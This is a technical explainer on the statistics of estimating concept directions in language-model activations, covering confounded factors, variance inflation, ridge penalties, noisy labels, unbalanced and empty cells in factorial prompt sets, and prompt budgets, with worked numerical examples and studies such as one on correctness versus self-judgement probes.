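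*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) sorts multiple-choice questions into four groups, by whether the model was confident and whether it was correct. To keep the confidence levels distinct, it counts only the most confident quarter of the questions as "confident" and only the least confident quarter as "uncertain". But this can't make confident mistakes as common as confident correct answers.

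Correlated properties cause the same problem in natural data. *ICON decomposition* (2026) gives the example of celebrity photographs, where beards and neckties occur almost only on men. The directions for beards and neckties nearly coincide, and steering an image generator towards neckties also adds facial hair.

Sometimes researchers can find existing examples of the rare combinations. Suppose a benchmark mixes easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends. "Correct" and "before the cutoff" are then nearly the same label, and a correctness probe may only detect that a question mentions 2025. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds questions about obscure older facts, which models often get wrong. Question difficulty is another confound. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026)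 points out that a correctness probe can succeed across questions by recognising the hard ones. Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question prevents this. These steps reduce the correlation but may not remove it, so regression has to account for what remains.

### What regression uses

In the 90/10/10/90 set of medical and sport prompts, the topic code t and the register code r have a correlation of 0.8. A regression on both codes estimates the topic vector a from only the part of t that r doesn't predict. The best prediction of t from r is 0.8r, which leaves these remainders:

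| Cell | Prompts | t − 0.8r |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, formal | 90 | 0.2 |
| Medicine, casual | 10 | 1.8 |
| Sport, formal | 10 | −1.8 |
| Sport, casual | 90 | −0.2 |

The estimate is

a = sum of (t − 0.8r) h / sum of (t − 0.8r)²

with both sums over all 200 prompts. The remainders are uncorrelated with r, so the register vector b drops out. (The interaction drops out too, but only because the cell counts are symmetrical. In general, uneven cells raise the question of how to weight the two registers.)

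The sum of squares is 180 × 0.04 + 20 × 3.24 = 72, and the 20 exceptions contribute 64.8 of it. Each casual medical prompt has nine times the weight of a formal one, so if a few of the ten casual medical prompts are unusual in some way, they will skew the topic direction.

### What it costs

With noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the variance of the estimate is σ²/72. In a balanced set of the same size it would be σ²/200. The ratio is the variance inflation factor, which for two factors with correlation ρ is

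VIF = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation | VIF | Balanced prompts that 200 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 182 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 38 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 4 |

At a correlation of 1 there are no exceptions left, and any two vectors with the right sum fit the data equally well.

With more than two factors, ρ² becomes the share of one factor's variance that all the others predict together, so pairwise correlations can understate the problem. If topic has a correlation of 0.5 with both register and format, and register and format are uncorrelated, they jointly predict half of topic's variance. The VIF is then 2, although either factor alone would give 1.3.

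*Unintended bias in the pursuit of collinearity solutions in fMRI analysis* (Mumford, Demidenko et al., 2025) gives 5 and 10 as the usual benchmarks for the variance inflation factor (VIF), which correspond to correlations of about 0.89 and 0.95. These benchmarks don't account for the number of prompts. A set of 2,000 prompts with a VIF of 10 still gives as precise an estimate as a balanced set of 200.

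The same paper warns against making the VIF look better by leaving out a correlated factor, which brings the confounding back, or by recoding the factors. In the medical set, the codes (t + r)/2 and (t − r)/2 are uncorrelated, because one of them is always zero, so each has an ideal VIF of 1. But their coefficients are a + b and a − b, so recovering a means averaging the two, and the variance of that average is still σ²/72. In one of the paper's brain-imaging examples, the recoded factors had a VIF of 1 while the comparison of interest had a VIF of 17.

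A third apparent remedy is to replace one factor with the part of it that the other doesn't predict. *Orthogonalization of Regressors in fMRI Models* (Mumford, Poline and Poldrack, 2015) shows that this only assigns the shared part to the other factor. If r − 0.8t replaces r, the coefficient of topic becomes a + 0.8b, the same as if register were left out of the regression. The standard error also falls, so the wrong estimate looks more reliable than the right one. In the paper's simulation, a stimulus had a true effect of 1 and the feedback after it had an effect of 2. With the feedback code adjusted this way, the estimated effect of the stimulus was about 3.

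Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that, in principle, a few exceptions to a correlation are enough to separate two concepts. They generated 382,459 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and correlated pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, by repeating sentences that had both. Probes tracked their own concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse. This decline looks like ordinary confounding, because each probe learned from one label with no adjustment for the other. Random error is probably not the reason, since even at a correlation of 0.9 a set of that size is about as informative as 70,000 balanced sentences.

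### Unrelated concepts can look opposed

Regression also correlates the errors in the two estimated directions. In the medical set, 180 prompts are either medical and formal or sport and casual, and these determine the sum a + b well. Only the other 20 provide information about the difference a − b. So if the estimate of a is too high in some coordinate, the estimate of b tends to be too low there, which keeps the sum about right. For two factors with correlation ρ, the errors have correlation −ρ, which is −0.8 here.

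In one coordinate this hardly matters, but across thousands it adds up. Suppose that activations have 4,096 coordinates with noise of standard deviation 1 in each, and that a and b are exactly orthogonal and both have length 10. The error in each estimated vector has an expected squared length of 4,096/72 ≈ 57, and the dot product of the two errors is about −0.8 × 57 ≈ −46. The estimated vectors then have a cosine of about

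−46 / (100 + 57) ≈ −0.29

This value would vary by only about 0.01 between samples, so a researcher could easily mistake it for evidence that the model represents medicine and formality as partial opposites. Without the adjustment, the same prompts would produce an error in the other direction, with a cosine of about 0.96 between the two differences in means.

More prompts shrink the negative cosine, to −0.04 with 2,000 prompts in the same proportions. Another solution is to split the prompts in half, as for interactions, and estimate a on one half and b on the other. The dot product is then correct on average, but the squared lengths in the cosine need their own split-half estimates.

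### Ridge penalties

Ridge regression makes correlated estimates more stable by penalising long coefficient vectors. The solution changes from (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀH to

B = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀH

where H now has one row per prompt and λ is the strength of the penalty. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the effect as shrinking poorly determined combinations of features. According to *Ridge Regularization* (2020), the less the data vary along a combination, the more ridge shrinks it.

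In the medical set, the poorly determined combination is a − b, which is what separates topic from register. Ridge multiplies the estimate of a + b by 360/(360 + λ) and the estimate of a − b by 40/(40 + λ). With λ = 40 these factors are 0.9 and 0.5, so the topic estimate is, on average,

0.45 (a + b) + 0.25 (a − b) = 0.7a + 0.2b

Some of the register shift is back in the topic direction. The table rescales the estimates so that a has a coefficient of 1:

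| Penalty λ | Topic direction | Random error per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 0.118σ |
| 10 | a + 0.10b | 0.109σ |
| 40 | a + 0.29b | 0.093σ |
| 200 | a + 0.59b | 0.075σ |
| Very large | a + 0.80b | 0.071σ |

The last row is the difference in means, so increasing the ridge penalty gradually moves the estimate from the adjusted direction back to the confounded one and reduces its noise. That may be worthwhile if register shifts activations only slightly, but not if it shifts them more than topic does.

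Researchers usually choose λ by how well the regression predicts held-out data. If the held-out prompts have the same 90/10 split, this check is not very sensitive to register being mixed into the direction, because a mixed direction still predicts most of those prompts well.

*Elliptical Insights* (2013) calls ridge regression a popular "if questionable" approach, because collinearity is essentially a problem with the data. Adding a few more prompts that break the correlation often helps more than any penalty. For example, adding ten casual medical prompts and ten formal sport prompts would make the set as informative as 131 balanced prompts, up from 72.

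### Confounds that are missing or badly measured

Regression can only adjust for factors that someone has labelled. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, labelled photographs of objects for 256 visual concepts and regressed image embeddings on all the labels at once, with a ridge penalty. They measured overlap as the root mean square of the cosines between concept directions. Overlap was 0.171 when they computed the directions as differences in means and 0.111 when they used the regression. Random directions in their 256-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 0.06, so the regression directions still overlapped considerably more than random ones would.

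Some of that overlap may be real overlap in the model. Some may also come from the penalty, concepts missing from the list, or errors in the labels, which a language model supplied. Zhou and Gerych acknowledge the last two problems. They then trained a small network on top of the embeddings, which cut the overlap to 0.057, but this changes the representation rather than measuring it more accurately.

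Even a small share of wrong labels weakens the adjustment considerably. Suppose a judge labels the register of the 200 medical and sport prompts and gets a random 10 per cent wrong. About 18 of the 100 medical prompts then have the label "casual", and half of those are really formal, compared with only one of the 82 sport prompts with that label. Among prompts with the same label, the medical ones are more often formal, so topic still predicts register after the adjustment. The regression gives a + 0.49b, compared with a + 0.8b without adjustment. With 2 per cent of the labels wrong, it would still give a + 0.15b.

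A larger set doesn't reduce this bias, and it makes a false positive in a significance test more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use the textbook example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, adjusting for the ratings left a statistically significant false relationship 92 per cent of the time.

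Researchers studying model behaviour often have to use rough measures of this kind. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tests whether a model's stated confidence predicts when it will abstain, after adjusting for correctness, the model's log probability and question difficulty. The difficulty score is the share of correct answers in 20 runs of GPT-4o. This score has a standard error of up to 0.11, and a question that is hard for GPT-4o may be easy for another model.

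Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that explicitly include measurement error. Hand-checking a random sample of prompt labels would give the error rate for such a model.

### Correct answers and answers the model accepts

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026), both factors describe the model's own behaviour: whether its answer is correct, and whether it labels that answer correct when asked afterwards. The two usually agree, so a direction derived from correct and incorrect answers could represent the model's judgement of its answer rather than the answer's correctness.

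Lu tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,549 maths problems with numerical answers and 17,856 questions about who played a certain film character. Each model answered every question eight times. For each question with at least one correct and one wrong answer, Lu drew one of each at random. Lu then asked the model, in a separate turn, whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers. This left between 362 and 2,780 pairs for each model and subject.

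The activations come from the last token of the answer, before the model sees the question about its belief. For Qwen2.5-7B on maths, the cells had these sizes:

| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,139 | 168 |
| Wrong | 1,719 | 588 |

The eight sets are balanced by construction on correctness but not on self-judgement. The correlation between the two labels, calculated from the published counts, ranges from 0.11 to 0.51, so the variance inflation factor is at most 1.35. This is a minor problem, perhaps because Lu excluded questions that a model always answered correctly.

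Lu computed the two main effects from the cell means, weighting the cells equally. These effects are 2a and 2b, where a is the shift due to correctness and b is the shift due to self-judgement. Their sum is exactly the mean of the correct, accepted answers minus the mean of the wrong, rejected ones, which is the contrast a researcher would get if the two factors always agreed.

To find out what each direction responds to, Lu tested it on the two conflict cells, which contain correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it accepts. A direction for correctness should score the former higher, and a direction for self-judgement the latter. The table gives the AUROC of each direction for its own label, averaged over the middle and later layers, when Lu fitted it on one subject and tested it on the other:

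| | Maths to films: self-judgement | Maths to films: correctness | Films to maths: self-judgement | Films to maths: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction always scored above chance (0.572 to 0.928) and the correctness direction always scored below it (0.167 to 0.441), although the correctness direction's confidence interval included 0.5 for OLMo-3-7B in the transfer from films to maths. An ordinary difference in means between correct and wrong answers, computed without self-judgement labels, also ranked the wrong, accepted answers higher in all eight transfers (0.567 to 0.874).

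The results were similar on new questions from the same subject. The self-judgement direction scored from 0.649 to 0.915, while the correctness direction was above chance only for Llama-3.1-8B on maths.

Lu concludes that a probe's success on a new subject doesn't show that it detects correctness. The results support this well, but they don't show that the models lack a correctness signal that generalizes across subjects.

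### How a correctness direction can score below chance

In the conflict cells, the two labels are exact opposites, because every correct answer there is one that the model rejects. An AUROC of 0.167 for correctness is therefore the same result as 0.833 for self-judgement. A direction with no relation to either label would score 0.5. Lu's own model of the activations shows how a perfectly estimated correctness direction can score lower than that. Let o = +1 for correct and −1 for wrong answers, and s = +1 for accepted and −1 for rejected ones. Relative to the grand mean, an activation is

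h = o a + s b + o s c + noise

The mean is a − b − c for correct, rejected answers and −a + b − c for wrong, accepted ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2a − 2b, without the interaction. If θ is the angle between a and b, projecting this difference on a gives

2(a · a − a · b) = 2|a| (|a| − |b| cos θ)

This is negative whenever |b| cos θ is greater than |a|. The correctness direction then ranks the conflict answers in the wrong order, because the larger self-judgement shift lies partly along it. If a and b were orthogonal, this could not happen within a subject.

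For example, let a = (1, 0) and b = (1.2, 1.6), so that b is twice as long as a and their cosine is 0.6, and let c be zero. The last column uses w = (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to b:

| Cell | Mean activation | Projection on a | Score with w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Correct, rejected | (−0.2, −1.6) | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, accepted | (0.2, 1.6) | 0.2 | −0.8 |
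| Wrong, rejected | (−2.2, −1.6) | −2.2 | −0.8 |

On a, correct answers score 2 higher than wrong ones among both accepted and rejected answers, but correct, rejected answers score lower than wrong, accepted ones. The scores with w separate correct from wrong answers perfectly, so the activations contain enough information to distinguish them.

Transfer works in the same way. If a′ is the correctness direction from the other subject, the difference is 2(a′ · a − a′ · b), which is negative if a′ has a larger dot product with the new subject's self-judgement shift than with its correctness shift.

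One of Lu's additional analyses suggests that this is what happened. Lu took the scores that the transferred correctness direction gave to answers in all four cells and regressed them on correctness, self-judgement and their interaction, comparing only answers to the same question. The coefficient of correctness was between 0.10 and 0.23 in all eight transfers, and every confidence interval was above zero. The coefficient of self-judgement was larger each time, from 0.35 to 0.69. So when self-judgement is held fixed, the correctness direction still ranks correct answers higher, even on a new subject, but it responds more strongly to self-judgement than to correctness. Lu also cautions that the two directions are named for how they were built, which doesn't mean that each responds to only one factor.

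Correlated errors are an unlikely explanation for the overlap, since they push the two estimated directions apart when the labels are positively correlated.

A better test of whether correctness can be read on a new subject would use a vector like w, which is orthogonal to the self-judgement direction. Lu tested only the two mean directions and says the results don't cover correctness predictors adapted to a task. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites Miao and Ungar's finding that a linear probe for accuracy was nearly orthogonal to the direction behind a model's stated confidence. This doesn't contradict Lu's results, since a trained probe can have weights like w even when the two shifts in the activations overlap.

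Lu's controls rule out several simpler explanations. The gap between the two AUROCs ranged from 0.138 to 0.761 in the main analysis. It stayed positive in all eight transfers, both after Lu adjusted for the answers' length and log probability and when Lu estimated both directions from differences between answers to the same question. It was also larger than the gaps from shuffled labels or random directions. None of these controls removes the overlap between the two directions, so they can't show whether correctness would be readable without it.

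The pattern also appeared on MMLU and TruthfulQA, two standard question sets that were not used to fit the directions. In all 16 tests, the self-judgement direction was above chance and the correctness direction was below it. In these tests, however, Lu inserted the answer letters instead of letting the models answer freely. All 16 gaps stayed positive when the models were asked for X or Y instead of "yes" or "no", but four were inconclusive because the conflict sets contained only 4 or 13 correct answers that were rejected.

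The sample is also limited to questions that a model answers both correctly and incorrectly, and to answers it judges confidently. For OLMo-3-7B, 362 of the 5,549 maths problems met these conditions. Self-judgement may also reflect how familiar or fluent an answer seems. Lu did not test whether steering the models along either direction would change their answers or judgements.

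## Uneven and empty cells

A balanced prompt set may become unbalanced if the model that writes the prompts refuses some combinations, a judge rejects rewrites that miss their assigned level, or the model under study declines to answer. Hollowell removed only 0.09 per cent of his stories, too few to matter, but losses do more damage when they fall mostly on one cell.

Suppose a researcher plans 100 prose prompts for each combination of topic and register. The writing model keeps turning casual medical questions into formal ones, and only 25 of them pass the check. The cell means below are those of the prose cells in the earlier worked example, where a = (2, 0), b = (1, 2) and c = (0, 1):

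| Cell | Prompts | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, formal | 100 | (10, 7) |
| Medicine, casual | 25 | (8, 1) |
| Sport, formal | 100 | (6, 5) |
| Sport, casual | 100 | (4, 3) |

### Weighting by prompts or by cells

Averaging over all 125 medical prompts gives the formal cell 80 per cent of the weight and yields (9.6, 5.8). Averaging the two cell means with equal weight yields (9, 4). The sport average is (5, 4) either way. The topic difference is (4.6, 1.8) if every prompt counts equally and (4, 0) if every cell does, and these two directions are 21 degrees apart. The first direction contains 0.6b + 0.6c because the surviving medical prompts are mostly formal.

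Weighting by count makes sense when the counts matter, for instance when they match how often each kind of text occurs in real use. Here they only reflect which prompts were hard for the writing model. With equal weights, the definition of the direction doesn't depend on how many prompts the filter removes from a cell.

Unequal counts do less harm when they are proportional, meaning that every topic has the same share of formal prompts. As shown earlier, the register shift then cancels from the difference in topic means, but the interaction doesn't. With 150 formal and 50 casual medical prompts, and 75 formal and 25 casual sport prompts, that difference is 2a + c = (4, 1).

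Adding register to the regression doesn't change the topic estimate, since register is uncorrelated with topic. But the product column tr has a correlation of 0.48 with t, and the regression gives (4, 0) only if it includes this column, with ±1 codes. So it is not enough to check that the factors are uncorrelated with each other.

### Sequential, adjusted and equal-weight tests

To test whether a factor has an effect on one coordinate, statisticians measure how much the unexplained variation falls when they add the factor to a model. In a balanced set this reduction, called a sum of squares, is the same whatever else the model contains. In an uneven set it isn't, and there are three conventions:

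- Type I (sequential) adds the factors one at a time. If topic comes first, the question is whether topic predicts the activation when nobody has accounted for register.
- Type II (adjusted) adds topic to a model that already contains register. The question is whether topic predicts anything further, assuming no interaction.
- Type III (equal-weight) adds topic to a model that already contains register and the interaction. With ±1 codes, the question is whether the topic effect, averaged equally over the registers, differs from zero.

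Al-Sarraj and Forkman (2023), in *Notes on correctness of p-values when analyzing experiments using SAS and R*, write out the three hypotheses in terms of cell means. Applied to the set with 25 casual medical prompts, each one compares a different pair of averages:

| Test of topic | Formal / casual weights, medicine | Formal / casual weights, sport | Difference tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, topic first | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% | (4.6, 1.8) |
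| Type II | 71% / 29% | 71% / 29% | (4, 0.86) |
| Type III | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | (4, 0) |

Type II uses the same register weights for both topics, so the register effect cancels. It gives more weight to the formal comparison, which has more medical prompts and is more precise, so its estimate of the topic effect includes part of the interaction. In the second coordinate, the topic effect averages zero over the two registers, yet with enough prompts both Type I and Type II would show an effect.

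Al-Sarraj and Forkman give an example with 15 animals on three diets. Each diet has three males, but the numbers of females are one, two and three. Females gained 2.9 units more weight than males when all animals are weighted equally, but only 0.7 more when all diets are. The p-values for sex were 0.009 (Type I), 0.083 (Type II) and 0.49 (Type III). A common R function, with R's default 0/1 codes, gave a p-value of 0.037 labelled Type III, but that test compares the sexes only on the first diet, which had one female.

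Statisticians disagree about whether to prefer Type II or Type III. McFarquhar (2016), in *Testable Hypotheses for Unbalanced Neuroimaging Data*, argues for Type II because it is often more powerful when there is no interaction. When there is one, he reasons, the main effect is uninformative and researchers should ignore it. The main argument for Type III is that its hypothesis doesn't depend on the cell counts.

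*Unbalanced 2 x 2 Factorial Designs and the Interaction Effect* (Landsheer and van den Wittenboer, 2015) uses simulations to compare 34 uneven 2 × 2 tables with balanced tables of the same size. Without an interaction, the tests detected a real main effect in 59 per cent of balanced samples, compared with 55 per cent of uneven samples using Type II sums of squares and 54 per cent using Type III. When the interaction coefficient was twice as large as those of the main effects, the Type III detection rate was about 5 percentage points below the balanced rate in every table. The Type II rate averaged 19 points above the balanced rate in 15 tables and 24 points below it in the other 19.

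For concept directions, I-don't-know-the-interaction is the usual situation, which favours equal weights.

Researchers rarely know in advance how large an interaction is, and using Type III has little downside when there is none. Those who want only a direction can skip the tests, as Arora and colleagues did, but they still have to choose the weights.

### Subspaces in uneven sets

Chemists and biologists have the same problem with spectra and metabolite profiles, which can have hundreds of coordinates. Their standard method is ANOVA simultaneous component analysis (ASCA), the principal component analysis of level vectors described earlier. It puts each factor's level vectors in an effect matrix with one row per observation.

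Classical ASCA computes the level vectors from plain averages. Madssen, Giskeødegård and colleagues (2021) note in *Repeated measures ASCA+ for analysis of longitudinal intervention studies* that this biases the vectors in uneven designs. ASCA+ instead estimates the vectors by regression with sum coding. In the medical set, this regression gives the equal-weight difference (4, 0) when the interaction is included.

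*WE-ASCA* (Ali, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the weighted-effect version, which changes the codes so that every column sums to zero over the observations. With 125 medical and 200 sport prompts, medicine is coded as 1 and sport as −125/200 = −0.625. The interaction column is then uncorrelated with the main effects, so the topic difference is (4, 0.86), the same as in a model without an interaction (the Type II answer).

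Even unbiased regression coefficients can leave a subspace mixed. Bertinetto, Engel and Jansen (2020), in *ANOVA simultaneous component analysis*, explain that the effect matrices of an uneven design are not orthogonal, so their principal components may also describe variation from other factors. Principal components depend on sums of squares over the observations, and in an uneven set these overlap. If topic and register have correlation ρ, and both codes average zero, the mean square of t a + r b is

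|a|² + |b|² + 2ρ (a · b)

With the a and b above and the 90/10/10/90 counts, this is 4 + 5 + 3.2 = 12.2. The 3.2 belongs to topic and register jointly, and the result depends on the rule for dividing it.

Bertinetto and colleagues demonstrate this with 12 simulated chemical reactions at three temperatures and with two catalysts. After they added a thirteenth observation, the sum of squares for temperature depended on the order in which the factors entered the model. It was 14.54 if temperature entered first and 13.43 if it entered second. A Type III correction removes this dependence, but rows for the same temperature then differ by catalyst. At 20 degrees, they are (−0.68, 0.47) with one catalyst and (−1.02, 0.71) with the other.

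With three or more levels, such a correction can change the leading component completely. Suppose three topics have 100 prompts each, with vectors (2, −1) for medicine, (−2, −1) for sport and (0, 2) for law. If register is balanced, the mean square is 2.67 for the first coordinate and 2 for the second, so the leading component lies along the first coordinate and separates medicine from sport.

Now suppose that 90 per cent of the medical prompts, 10 per cent of the sport prompts and half of the law prompts are formal. Correcting for register removes the part of the medicine–sport contrast that register predicts, and the first mean square falls to 1.53. The leading component now separates law from the other two topics and is at right angles to the old one. This happens even if the regression estimates all three vectors perfectly. Running the principal component analysis on the three level vectors,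 with one row per topic, avoids this, but a noisy estimate from a topic with very few prompts then counts as much as the others.

Ali and colleagues compared the three methods on 485 spectra of mouse tissue by checking whether the shares of variance added up to 100 per cent. The totals were 108.6 per cent for classical ASCA, 93.3 for ASCA+ and 96.0 for the weighted-effect version, which they judged the best. This criterion is weak because, as Camacho and colleagues point out, Type I shares always add up exactly, which hides the imbalance.

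Comparing each method's results with those from balanced data is more informative. *Efficiently handling high‐dimensional data from multifactorial designs with unequal group sizes* (de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison and found that ASCA+ agreed better with the balanced solution than classical ASCA or the weighted-effect version did. The paper's own method, rebalanced ASCA, did about as well as ASCA+ and also produces orthogonal effect matrices.

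### What the remedies cost

A researcher with 25 casual medical prompts and 100 in every other cell can discard prompts, reweight the cells, use a regression or write more text. The table gives the standard error of the equal-weight topic difference in one coordinate, with prompt noise of standard deviation 1. It assumes that the same 100 scenarios were meant to appear in all four cells. In the last column, scenarios also vary with a standard deviation of 3:

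| Remedy | Scenarios don't vary | Scenarios vary |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the 25 complete scenarios | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Keep everything, weight cells equally | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Regression with interaction and a column per scenario | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Write the 75 missing prompts | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Discarding incomplete scenarios removes 225 good prompts, but it works better than equal weighting when scenarios vary a lot, because scenario differences cancel only if all four cells contain the same scenarios. A regression with a column for each scenario also cancels these differences and keeps every prompt, but it assumes that a scenario shifts activations by the same amount in every cell.

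Researchers sometimes discard a whole level, as Elhelo and colleagues did with sentence completion. This leaves a complete table but limits the conclusions to the remaining levels.

Reweighting makes each casual medical prompt count four times as much as a formal one, so a few odd prompts can distort the direction. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* offers a rule of thumb for variance decompositions:

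 most cells should have at least 20 to 30 responses, and very few should have fewer than about five. Below that range, *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) recommends partial pooling, which pulls a noisy cell mean towards the value that the other data suggest. If that value comes from an additive model, pooling shrinks the interaction and moves the topic difference from (4, 0) towards (4, 0.86).

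Work with activations may require more prompts than this rule implies. If activations have 4,096 coordinates with noise of standard deviation 1 in each, and the true topic vector has length 10, the estimated topic vector has a cosine of about 0.95 with the true one when all four cells have 100 prompts. The cosine falls to 0.92 if one cell has only 25 prompts and to 0.79 if it has five. Copying the 25 prompts until there are 100 gives the same mean as reweighting, but software that treats the copies as independent will report half the correct standard error for that cell.

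Writing more text gives the most precise estimate, but the writing model has already failed to produce the missing prompts. If a second model writes only those 75, its style becomes a confound in that cell. Having it write some prompts for every cell avoids this.

Equal weights also can't correct for a filter that removes particular kinds of scenario. Suppose half the scenarios are risky and shift activations by v, and the other half are harmless and shift them by −v. If refusals leave 5 risky and 20 harmless casual medical prompts, that cell's mean moves by −0.6v and the equal-weight topic difference by −0.3v. Keeping only scenarios with a prompt left in every cell removes this error, but the result describes mostly harmless requests.

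### Empty cells

If no casual medical prompts survive, three cell means remain:

- medicine, formal = m + a + b + c
- sport, formal = m − a + b − c
- sport, casual = m − a − b + c

Three means can't determine four vectors, so the usual solution is to assume that c is zero. The estimated topic difference is then the formal medical mean minus the formal sport mean, or (4, 2). This equals 2a + 2c, the effect of topic in formal text only. Similarly, the estimated register difference is (2, 2), the effect of register in sports text, whereas the average effect over both topics is (2, 4).

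The additive model predicts (8, 5) for the empty cell, but the true mean was (8, 1). The error can't be detected from the data, because a model with three vectors fits three means perfectly whatever c is. Adding prompts to the other cells doesn't help. Without independent evidence that the interaction is small, the researcher should report (4, 2) as the topic direction for formal text.

Larger tables allow a partial check of additivity. A 3 × 3 table with one empty cell has eight means, and an additive model fits them with five vectors, so interactions among the filled cells can show up as a poor fit. A good fit makes the prediction for the empty cell more plausible, but that combination could still be an exception. Researchers who leave cells out on purpose to save prompts rely on similar assumptions.

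### When one factor fixes another

Some cells are empty because the combination can't exist. A city's country fixes its continent, so no prompt set can pair France with both Europe and Asia. In statistical terms, country is nested in continent. A model of these two factors has a vector for each continent and a deviation for each country from its continent's average. Camacho and colleagues explain that a model of nested factors has no interaction between them. Register can still be crossed with both country and continent.

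The vector for Europe depends on which European countries are in the set. If the European countries are mostly rich and the Asian ones mostly poor, the continent direction includes wealth. Adding more prompts about the same countries doesn't change this, but choosing both rich and poor countries on each continent does.

The number of countries also limits how certain the result can be. Camacho and colleagues analyse 54 blood samples from 18 breast cancer patients, three from each, to compare patients who responded to chemotherapy with those who didn't. Patients are nested in the two groups, so the variation between groups has to be judged against the variation between patients, which gave a ratio of 2.8. Using the leftover variation among samples instead would have given 5.5 and overstated the evidence.

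Putting both nested factors in a regression can also make the broader one seem irrelevant. Ali and colleagues fitted a model with one factor for the 47 individual mice and another for sex. Each mouse has only one sex, so the mouse factor already predicts it. Both ASCA+ and the weighted-effect version therefore gave sex a share of zero, and would have done so however strongly sex affected the spectra. A regression with a separate column for every country would likewise leave nothing for continent to explain.

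## How many factors a prompt budget can support

Each new factor multiplies the number of cells. Three factors with two levels each make 8 cells, and seven make 128. Five factors with four levels each make 4⁵ = 1,024 cells, so even ten prompts per cell would mean 10,240 prompts. However, the precision of a main effect depends on the total number of prompts, not on how many cells they fill, so estimating main effects doesn't require many prompts in each cell.

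### Why extra factors cost little precision

In a balanced set of N prompts with two-level factors, N/2 prompts are formal and N/2 are casual. If the noise in one coordinate has standard deviation σ, each of the two averages has variance 2σ²/N, and their difference has variance

4σ²/N

The number of other factors doesn't appear in this formula. A formal medical list counts towards the formal, medical and list averages, so every prompt adds information about every factor.

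The obvious alternative is to change one factor at a time. A researcher would write a baseline group, such as casual prose about sport, and then one more group per factor, with only that factor changed. With k factors, each of the k + 1 groups gets N/(k + 1) prompts. Each effect is the difference between one group and the baseline, so its variance is 2(k + 1)σ²/N, which is (k + 1)/2 times the variance in the crossed set. For a crossed set of 256 prompts, the comparison looks like this:

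| Two-level factors | Cells | Prompts per cell | Variance of each main effect | Prompts for the same precision, one factor at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 32 | σ²/64 | 512 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | σ²/64 | 768 |
| 7 | 128 | 2 | σ²/64 | 1,024 |

Enlarging the baseline group lowers the ratio slightly, from 3 to 2.6 for five factors with the best split. Writing a separate prompt set for each factor is worse, because dividing N prompts among k sets multiplies the variance by k.

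Changing one factor at a time also measures each effect only with the other factors at baseline, which makes interactions hard to interpret. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) crosses output format, persona and urgency at three levels each, for 27 cells, and measures the model's output rather than its activations. It defines the three-way interaction as the result for a combination minus the baseline and the three single-factor changes, but this quantity also includes the two-way interactions.

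The earlier eight-cell example shows the problem. Casual prose about sport has a mean of (4, 3). Changing only the topic adds (4, −2), changing only the register adds (2, 2), and changing only the format adds (−2, 2). Adding all three changes to the starting mean gives a prediction of (8, 5) for formal medical lists, but their actual mean is (8, 9). The gap of (0, 4) comes entirely from the interaction between topic and register, since the three-way interaction is zero.

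Extra levels reduce precision. With four levels, a comparison of two of them uses only half of the prompts, so its variance is 8σ²/N. Effects estimated within a subset of the prompts are also less precise. For example, the effect of topic in formal lists alone has four times the variance of the overall effect.

### From the number of prompts to the accuracy of a direction

A direction has thousands of coordinates, and each one has some error. Let V be the total within-cell variance, summed over all coordinates, and let L be the length of the true difference in means. The error vector then has an expected squared length of 4V/N. In a space with many dimensions it is almost at right angles to the true difference, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the approximate cosine between the estimated and true directions:

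expected cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + 4V / (N L²))

Suppose that activations have 4,096 coordinates with noise of standard deviation 1 in each, so that V = 4,096:

| Length of the true difference | 200 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Doubling the length of the difference has the same effect on the cosine as quadrupling the number of prompts. A clearer contrast between the levels can therefore greatly reduce the number of prompts needed, provided the stronger wording doesn't bring in other properties. For a difference of length 10, a cosine of 0.9 takes about 700 prompts, 0.95 about 1,500, and 0.99 about 8,100. If a few directions contain most of the noise, the cosine will vary more between samples than these figures suggest.

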